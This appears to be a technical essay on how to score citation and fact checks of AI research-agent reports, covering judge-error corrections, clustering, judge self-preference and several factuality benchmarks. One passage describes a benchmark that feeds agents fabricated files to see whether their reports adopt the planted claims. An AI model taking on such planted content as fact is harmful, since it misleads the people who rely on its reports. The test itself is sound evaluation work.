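The weight λ, normally between 0 and 1, is larger when the judge's verdicts track the human labels closely. Suppose people find 78% of the 200 labelled claims supported, while the judge approves 80% of those claims and 82% of all 1,000. The labelled sample was apparently a little worse than average, so the estimate is adjusted upward. With a λ of 0.7, which is about right for this judge, it becomes 78% + 0.7 × (82% − 80%) = 79.4%.

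| Method | Judge verdicts | Human labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 1,000 | 0 | ±2.4 points, ignoring judge errors |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1,000 | 200 | ±7.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,000 | 200 | ±4.4 points |

How much the judge helps depends on R², the share of the variation in human labels that its verdicts explain. The margin can shrink by at most 1 − √(1 − R²). For the lenient judge, R² is about 46%, so the margin can shrink by at most 26%. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges with workers' ratings of AI responses, R² was at most 8.5%, so the margin could shrink by at most 4.3% and the judge added almost nothing.

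*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference sometimes does worse than human labels alone when labels are very scarce. The paper's software package, evalstats, sets a minimum of 15 labels. That is still very few for a citation check, because 15 random claims from a good report might include only one or two unsupported ones.

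### One correction for several agents

Labelling a separate sample for every agent is expensive. A benchmark could instead measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use them for all agents. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid even if the share of supported claims differs between the labelled sample and the reports, so a benchmark can include extra bad citations in the sample to measure specificity well. Basic prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs a labelled sample that is representative of the agent's own claims.

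But using the same two rates for every agent is safe only if the judge is equally reliable on every agent's claims. Suppose two agents each have a true share of 80%, but the judge's specificity is 0.70 on one agent's plainly written claims and 0.50 on the other's jargon-filled claims. The raw scores are 82% and 86%. Correcting both with the rates from the plain claims gives 80% and 86.2%, which widens the false gap from 4 points to 6.2.

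Fiedler found a real case of this with two language models answering biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true difference, so neither method made up for the judge's errors.

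Error rates can also change during a study. Naboulsi's judge labelled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, 49.1% of the next 7,500 and 49.8% of the rest, although the mix of citations hardly changed. Something about the judge or its search tools had shifted, so labels from the first phase wouldn't have been representative of the later phases. Such a shift usually shrinks the differences between compared groups if it affects them equally, but it can create or reverse a difference if it doesn't. Naboulsi's tests of whether the drift was equal across groups gave mixed results for the different prompts, but showed no sign that it depended on a model's stage of training.

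*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. A judge decided whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled sample didn't include any pairs of human comments, but the larger set did, and the researchers acknowledge not testing whether the same rates apply to those pairs.

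### Claims from the same report

The margins above assume that claims are independent, but claims from one report share a topic, a writing style and often a source. If an agent misreads one paper, five claims may fail together. Statisticians call this clustering, and it makes the true margin wider than the one the simple formula gives.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how much clustering multiplies the variance:

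design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the average number of claims per report, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a report. With 20 reports, 50 claims per report and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 claims carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 2.4 to 5.8 points for the raw 82% score, and from 7.1 to 10.7 points for the score with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Checking 20 claims in each of 50 reports would also take 1,000 verdicts, but the raw score's margin would be about 4 points. For the same number of verdicts, it is therefore better to check more reports than more claims per report.

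The value of ρ here is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, allowing for clusters of six comparisons widened the intervals by 11 to 27%, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. Larger clusters widen intervals more. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for model evaluations, cites a finding from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that standard errors can more than triple when clustering is taken into account.

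Resampling whole reports is a simple way to allow for clustering. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does this with scientific papers that contain planted errors. A program draws papers at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats both steps 5,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a corrected citation score, the program should also resample the human-labelled claims each time. To compare two agents that answered the same questions, it should resample questions and keep both agents' reports on each question together.

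Even standard errors that allow for clustering become unreliable with few reports. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that they need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time give one 8 to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard intervals for small or clustered samples. A ranking of agents based on 20 reports each should therefore be treated as provisional unless the gaps between their scores are large.

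### Judges related to the writer

A judge may be more lenient towards text from an agent that uses the same model as the judge or a related one. This would lower the specificity in the formula for that agent's claims and give the agent an undeserved lead.

The most relevant evidence comes from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. Its judge models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average, so it combines several judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect between related models. Models from four open families chose the better of two answers, and no model judged its own answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Judges also tended to favour text they found easy to predict, which statistically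 explained much of the effect. Such preferences should matter less when a judge decides whether a page contains a fact than when it chooses between two answers.

Other results are mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 judges favoured their own answers over others of equal quality, 9 did the opposite, and 3 were close to neutral. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) mentions a study that found self-preference when the prompt concerned style, but not when it concerned facts in retrieved documents. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. A citation check would miss bad claims if its judge behaved like this.

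So the bias may be small or even reversed for a given judge, but benchmark designers can't assume this. They should use a judge from a different developer than the agents where possible, or measure specificity separately for each agent. Adding a second judge helps less if both make the same mistakes. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the 235 verifier errors in the cardiology audit, it repeated 113 of them. Both models came from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 had also written the answers.

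### What to publish with a score

Fiedler proposes a checklist for any evaluation with a judge model, and most of it carries over to citation checks. Together with the problems specific to research reports, a sound score needs the following beside it:

- **The raw counts** and the raw score, with a statement of whether the headline figure is corrected and by which method.
- **Sensitivity and specificity**, with intervals and the number of labelled claims behind each. In the earlier example, 40 unsupported claims would pin down a specificity of 70% only to within about 14 points.
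- How people chose and labelled those claims, and whether one sample served several agents. If it did, readers also need J for each agent and the difference between them.
- The share of claims that extraction missed in hand-checked reports, and how the missed claims would have scored.
- The number of reports as well as claims, and an interval that treats reports as the unit. It should also state which sources of uncertainty it includes.
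- The judge's exact version, prompt and dates of use, and whether it comes from the same developer as any of the agents.

If J is low, or clearly differs between agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking whichever estimate looks best. For a citation benchmark, that could mean publishing the scores without ranking the agents.

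## Why support by a source is not the same as truth

Sources can support 80% of the cited claims in a report without about 80% of the report being true. Inferring the second figure from the first assumes that the cited sources are right, that they represent the wider evidence, that the uncited claims are as reliable as the cited ones, and that a claim is false whenever its source doesn't support it.

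A formula separates these assumptions. Take a report with one citation per cited claim. C is citation coverage, and S is citation precision. Let a be the share of supported claims that are true, b the share of cited but unsupported claims that are true, and u the share of uncited claims that are true. The true share of the whole report is then

T = C × [S × a + (1 − S) × b] + (1 − C) × u

The share of a report's claims that are true (T) equals its citation precision (S) if every supported claim is true (a = 1), every cited but unsupported claim is false (b = 0), and uncited claims are true as often as cited ones. Suppose instead that 70% of the claims have citations (C) and the sources support 80% of those. Suppose also that 95% of the supported claims are true, as are 60% of the cited but unsupported ones. Then 88% of the cited claims are true. If 90% of the uncited claims are also true,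 89% of all the claims in the report are true. If only half of the uncited claims are true, the total falls to 77%. A citation check would give both reports the same scores because it measures only coverage (C) and precision (S).

### Wrong, outdated and unsuitable sources

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, gives an example of a false claim that its source supports. An agent stated that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. It had retrieved someone's reading notes on Benjamin Graham's book *The Intelligent Investor*. The notes gave that figure, so a check against them would approve the claim. But the book itself gives a historical average of about 2.5% and uses 3% as an assumption about the future.

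Other sources become outdated. Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports it, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The 2024 study covers a broader range of conditions, so specialists could disagree about whether it refutes the older claim. A report that cited only the 2011 study would pass a citation check even though it left out the dispute.

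There is little direct evidence on how often supported claims are false. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 agents, whose own retrieved material supported about 174,000 claims. An AI auditor refuted only 231 of these, or about one in 750. This is encouraging, but the auditor could reuse the same material to decide whether a claim was true. It looked further only when the evidence seemed insufficient or conflicting, so it could easily have missed a plausible error in a single source.

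In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI systems cite suitable kinds of source. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten chatbots with web search and collected 761,495 citations whose pages they could read. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each citing sentence with the cited page and classified the page by type. A table listed the suitability of each type for each subject, since a personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Panels of ten specialists per subject checked these ratings.

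Of the citations checked, 30.6% misrepresented the cited page and 27.1% led to an unsuitable type of source. The two problems mostly affected different citations. The published percentages imply that about 30% of the citations that represented their page accurately still led to an unsuitable source.

A check of support alone would also have misleadingly ranked Claude Haiku above GPT-5. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable, compared with 8.0% of GPT-5's. Seo and colleagues attribute most of the differences in source choice to the companies' search systems, because models from the same company cited similar kinds of page. The judge may have inflated GPT-5's misrepresentation rate, because GPT-5 cited many official pages, which can be long, and a small judge model may overlook evidence in a long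 document.

Seo and colleagues rated types of source and didn't test whether each page was true, so the 27.1% isn't an error rate for the pages. Their ratings wouldn't show that a blog was right or that a government page was out of date. They also chose forums where companies have a commercial interest in the answers, and they tested chatbot answers rather than research reports. Their results still give good reason to record the type of source next to each verdict.

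People sometimes plant false sources. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a test in which research agents receive fabricated files and can also search the web. The judge counts a failure only if the report adopts the planted claim as its own conclusion. A report that mentions the claim and contrasts it with public evidence passes. An ordinary citation check would miss this difference, because the fabricated file supports both a sentence that asserts the claim and one that only describes what the file says.

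### Selective evidence

Even if every source is right, the agent may have found an unrepresentative set. Suppose there are 20 equally good studies of a drug, of which ten found a benefit and ten didn't. The agent has an 80% chance of finding each positive study and a 20% chance of finding each negative one, perhaps because it searched for "benefits of" the drug. It finds eight positive studies and two negative ones, and the report concludes that most studies show a benefit. That conclusion is wrong, even though all ten citations are accurate and together support it.

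If we knew those chances, we could correct the count. Dividing the eight positive studies by 0.8 and the two negative ones by 0.2 gives ten of each, which recovers the even split. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) adapts it to research agents in a method called CESS, which uses the search log. The adaptation is difficult because each document an agent reads affects its next query and its decision to stop. If some documents had no chance of selection, CESS gives a range, because weighting can't account for studies that the search could never have found.

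*ReportBench*, a benchmark built from published survey papers, roughly measures how selective agents are. Li and colleagues had a model write 100 research requests, each with an existing survey as its ideal answer. They then compared each agent's references with the survey's; the surveys had 153 references on average.

| Agent | References per report | Share also in the survey | Share of the survey's references found |
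|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 38.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 14.5% | 3.6% |

Gemini's agent cited three times as many sources as OpenAI's but found hardly any more of the survey's references, so a long reference list is weak evidence that an agent has covered a field. However, a short report doesn't need 153 references, and choosing different papers from those in the survey isn't necessarily a bias.

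### Claims without support

*ReportBench* also tested the claims that a citation check would skip. For cited statements, GPT-4o found the most relevant passage in the source and judged whether it matched. For uncited ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each searched the web and voted three times on whether the statement was correct. These are the results from July 2025:

| Agent | Cited statements per report | Matched their source | Uncited statements per report | Judged correct |
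|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.9% | 38.9 | 95.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.9% | 49.6 | 92.2% |

The two percentages don't show that uncited statements are more reliable than cited ones, because they measure different things and come from different judges. A cited statement that doesn't match its source may still be true, and the web-connected models never voted on the cited statements. The voters may also have been lenient. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two judges, had the study's highest share of correct uncited statements, at 98.5%.

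The results show how much source support and truth can differ. In an average report by OpenAI's agent, the cited sources supported about 70 of the 127 statements, or 55%. Adding the 37 uncited statements that the voters accepted raises the share to 84%, not including any statements that are true but don't match their cited sources.

Seo and colleagues describe a case in which all ten chatbots reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, though their citations differed in accuracy. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately. Models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations misrepresented the page.

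*AgenticFinBench* checks whether a claim is supported separately from whether it is true. It has 230 questions based on real requests to financial agents, and it tests 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. An AI auditor first checks whether the record of the agent's searches and calculations supports a claim. If it does, the claim counts as grounded, even without a citation in the answer. The auditor then decides whether the claim is true, looking for outside evidence if necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination only if it is both ungrounded and refuted. Financial experts agreed with about 92% of the auditor's verdicts on each question, roughly as often as they agreed with one another.

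In one answer, GPT-6 Astra explained that the cost of capital includes both the interest that lenders charge and the return that investors demand. This is correct, but the agent hadn't retrieved any source for it. If every ungrounded claim counted as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims, depending on the agent, would be false alarms. The two extremes are these:

| Agent | Grounded | Ungrounded but true | Ungrounded, not settled | Ungrounded and false |
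|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on Codex CLI | 83.8% | 14.8% | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 96.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.62% |

DeepSeek's agent was better grounded than GPT-6 Astra but made up more false claims. At least one hallucination appeared in 41.7% of its answers, compared with 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. Its answers contained about four times as many claims, but its error rate per claim was also much higher. A missing source was also a much stronger sign of error in its answers. Among ungrounded claims that the auditor could settle, 29.5% were false for DeepSeek's agent and 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

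Agents seem to rely on memory mostly when a question is easy. Averaged over the 18 agents, about 36% of claims were true but ungrounded at the two easiest difficulty levels, compared with 13–16% at the two hardest. This may also explain some of the high scores for uncited statements in *ReportBench*. It would be risky to assume that an uncited claim is as reliable when it is the main finding of a report on an obscure subject.

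### Why grounding is still worth measuring

Citation checks are still useful, because a citation lets a reader check a claim without having to trust the agent. If a report cites a marketing blog for a claim about vitamins, the reader can see that and look for a better source. Without a source, the reader has nothing to inspect, and a true claim looks the same as a false one. Even if an agent writing from memory is right 95% of the time, the reader still has to find the 5% of claims that are wrong.

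This defence depends on somebody following the links, and Seo and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely do. They also cite studies in which more citations made an answer seem more credible, whether or not the sources supported it. But these findings strengthen the case for automatic checks, because if readers trust citations without opening them, someone else should check whether that trust is justified.

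A checker can also give separate verdicts on whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. In *CompareDR*, Wu and colleagues let evidence from a new search change the verdict on a fact but not the verdict on the original citation. A true claim that its source doesn't support then needs a better citation, while a false claim needs correcting even if its source supports it.

### Experts and known answers

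*DeepFact* is the most thorough attempt to judge claims in research reports against the wider literature. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author paper. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty. From the resulting reports, they chose the three they felt most confident about checking, one from each of three research agents, and judged 40 important or risky claims in each report.

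The final test set includes 143 of the hidden claims with known answers. In 120 of them, the researchers had planted an error that resembled mistakes they had seen agents make. For example, they credited two studies of antibiotic resistance to each other's authors, changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300, and described one of several influences on language learners' listening scores as the main one. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source supported. The experts knew that the task included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

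Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 claims contained planted errors and only 23 were true. The experts made 56 mistakes, so even if they rejected every true claim, they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors. Most researchers who validate a judge model treat labels from similar experts as the correct answers.

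### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues responded by making the labels open to revision. Their procedure, audit-then-score, works like this:

1. An AI verifier judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasons for the current label and accepts the change if the new evidence is stronger.
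4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the verifier receives its score on that version.

The experts acted as auditors for three rounds. The first two changes of agent each introduced a stronger verifier, and the third round used a stronger model. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to 85.3% and 90.9%.

In the first round, the agent was right and the expert wrong on 28% of all hidden claims, and the experts accepted the correction in four fifths of those cases. When the expert was right and the agent wrong, the expert resisted in about five cases out of six, so the experts weren't simply deferring to the AI. The published breakdown puts the agent's own accuracy at about 73%, so the expert and the agent together did better than either alone. Some of the later improvement may come from the experts reviewing the same claims several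 times.

The final 90.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because rejecting every claim would have got only ten fewer right. Most of the hidden claims were planted errors, so the result is much better evidence about catching errors than about recognising true claims.

The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work. The initial labelling took about two thirds of the experts' time on the test set, and the three audit rounds took the rest. In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, so people building a benchmark could save some auditing time with little loss of accuracy.

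### Snippets and whole documents

Huang and colleagues used the resulting benchmark to compare automatic fact-checkers. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and plans several web searches. It summarises the documents it finds, then goes back to each one with specific questions about details the summary may have left out. If there still isn't enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict. Older checkers such as SAFE rely on search-engine snippets.

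The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports. All the checkers below used GPT-4.1 except the last.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims approved | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore (snippets) | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT (snippets) | 55.0% | 51.2% | Negligible |
| SAFE (snippets) | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE (snippets) | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents (general agent) | 68.8% | 86.7% | $0.62 |
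| GPT-Researcher (general agent) | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | Not published |

All the snippet-based checkers, not just SAFE, rejected many good claims. Judging from the published figures, GPT-Researcher instead approved around three quarters of the unsupported claims, often because a page covered the right topic.

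The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older checkers. They judge small claims, but the benchmark labels whole sentences, so Huang and colleagues rejected a sentence if the checker rejected any part of it. If a checker correctly approved 85% of true parts and its errors were independent, it would approve only 52% of true sentences with four parts. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the verdicts were combined.

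Checking a report with 120 claims would cost $139 with DeepFact-Eval, or $25 if the claims were checked in groups of ten. DEER's citation check with grouped claims would cost less than 50 cents.

### Can a benchmark drift towards its models?

Audit-then-score lets a verifier influence the labels it is scored against. Suppose a verifier agrees with 80 of 100 labels and challenges the other 20. If the auditor accepts 12 challenges, those labels change and the verifier's score rises from 80% to 92%. If four of those 12 challenges were persuasive but wrong, the verifier has gained four points from its own mistakes, and a later verifier that judges those four claims correctly will lose points.

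DeepFact-Eval challenged the labels before Huang and colleagues scored it on the revised set. The version with GPT-4.1 was the challenger in the second round and the version with GPT-5 in the third, while checkers such as SAFE had no chance to challenge any labels. This probably favours DeepFact-Eval, though it is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 20 points over the snippet-based checkers.

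The auditor sees only the claims on which the verifier and the labels disagree, so errors they share are harder to find. In the first round, the expert and the agent were both wrong on the same 11% of the hidden claims, and none of those errors were corrected. Using different verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes, but all three challengers ran on OpenAI models.

Huang and colleagues plan to have AI auditors make most future updates. They propose to keep testing accuracy on the hidden claims, publish every version with a list of changes, and have experts review the labels again once updates have changed 5% of the verdicts, or about 31 claims in the test set. These rules are sensible, but planted errors have clear answers, so a benchmark could keep a perfect score on them while its labels for debatable claims drifted towards the verdicts of a few models. A better safeguard would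 be for experts to label a fresh random sample of claims without seeing any model's verdict, and then use the evidence to resolve their differences.

Tests on older benchmarks offer some outside evidence, but they need the same caution. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After reviewing the 29 disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. They counted 12 cases in its favour because SciFact's evidence didn't justify the label. Experts had preferred its answer in four of the ten cases they could resolve, so the researchers also credited it with 40% of the other 17. But poor evidence for a label doesn't prove that the opposite verdict is right. Reviewing only the disagreements also can't lower a verifier's score, because it leaves out the cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong.

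### Other checks on the open web

*DeepResearchEval* checks both cited and uncited statements. Its agent, which runs on GPT-5-mini, takes statements about such things as numbers, dates and events from each part of a report and searches the web for evidence. It labels each one right, wrong or unknown. The benchmark covers 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems, collected between August and November 2025. Four of the nine show the range:

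| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 87.0 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.0 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 61.3 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

All nine systems had more unknown statements than wrong ones. The headline score counts both as failures, so it isn't a measure of truth either. If we leave out the unknown statements, the share that is right rises to 80% for Perplexity and 96% for Manus. The true figures probably lie between the scores with and without the unknown statements, unless the agent's verdicts are very inaccurate.

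Those verdicts are uncertain. Four experts checked 80 statements and agreed with the agent on 73%. In another review, an expert with help from GPT-5.2 examined 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them. This suggests the agent is more than 73% accurate, but the review again covered only disagreements, and GPT-5.2 came from the same company as the agent's model.

AI companies also publish error rates for individual claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5's release in 2025, shows that 4.5% of claims from GPT-5's reasoning model were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of the GPT-5 model's answers and 22.0% of o3's. These answers averaged only seven or eight correct claims. At a 4.5% error rate, a research report with 90 claims would have about four errors,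 and its claims are often harder to get right.

### Omissions and faulty reasoning

A report can mislead even if every claim in it is true. For example, it might accurately describe five benefits of a drug but omit that the drug damages the liver. Checking each claim would not reveal the omission, because the omission is not a claim. *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats factuality and coverage as complementary for this reason. Measuring coverage requires a list of facts that a good report should contain, as in DeepResearch Bench II.

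A report can also draw a bad conclusion from true claims. Suppose it correctly states, with good sources, that a drug halved relapses in patients under 40 and that most of a clinic's patients are over 60, then recommends the drug to the clinic. Those two facts don't justify the recommendation. The recommendation may not even reach the judge, because some extractors, such as the one in *AgenticFinBench*, skip forecasts, opinions and recommendations.

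The same benchmark suggests that such problems are much more common than invented facts. Hallucinations made up at most 2.4% of any agent's claims, but the answers failed 22% of the criteria for explanation and reasoning. The largest group of failures, 46%, concerned how events affect profits or share prices. The 22% shows how much a check of individual facts leaves untested, but it isn't an error rate, because an answer can fail a criterion by leaving out an explanation as well as by reasoning badly.

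The benchmark *ReportLogic* (2026) evaluates the logic of research reports at three levels. A reader should be able to follow one line of analysis through the report, understand each step from the context provided, and trace each conclusion to the claims that support it. The third level is closest to a citation check, but the support for a conclusion lies inside the report instead of in a cited source. In the clinic's case, a judge would have to notice that evidence about patients under 40 doesn't support a recommendation for patients over 60.

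Judge models also have trouble with this task. When the researchers tested judges on reports they had altered, general-purpose judges often responded to superficial features such as length, and judges that reasoned at length before answering could miss broken links between claims and conclusions. The researchers instead trained a specialised judge, LogicJudge, on human ratings. Anyone who adds a reasoning score to a citation check should first test the judge on reports in which every fact is true and only the conclusion is wrong.
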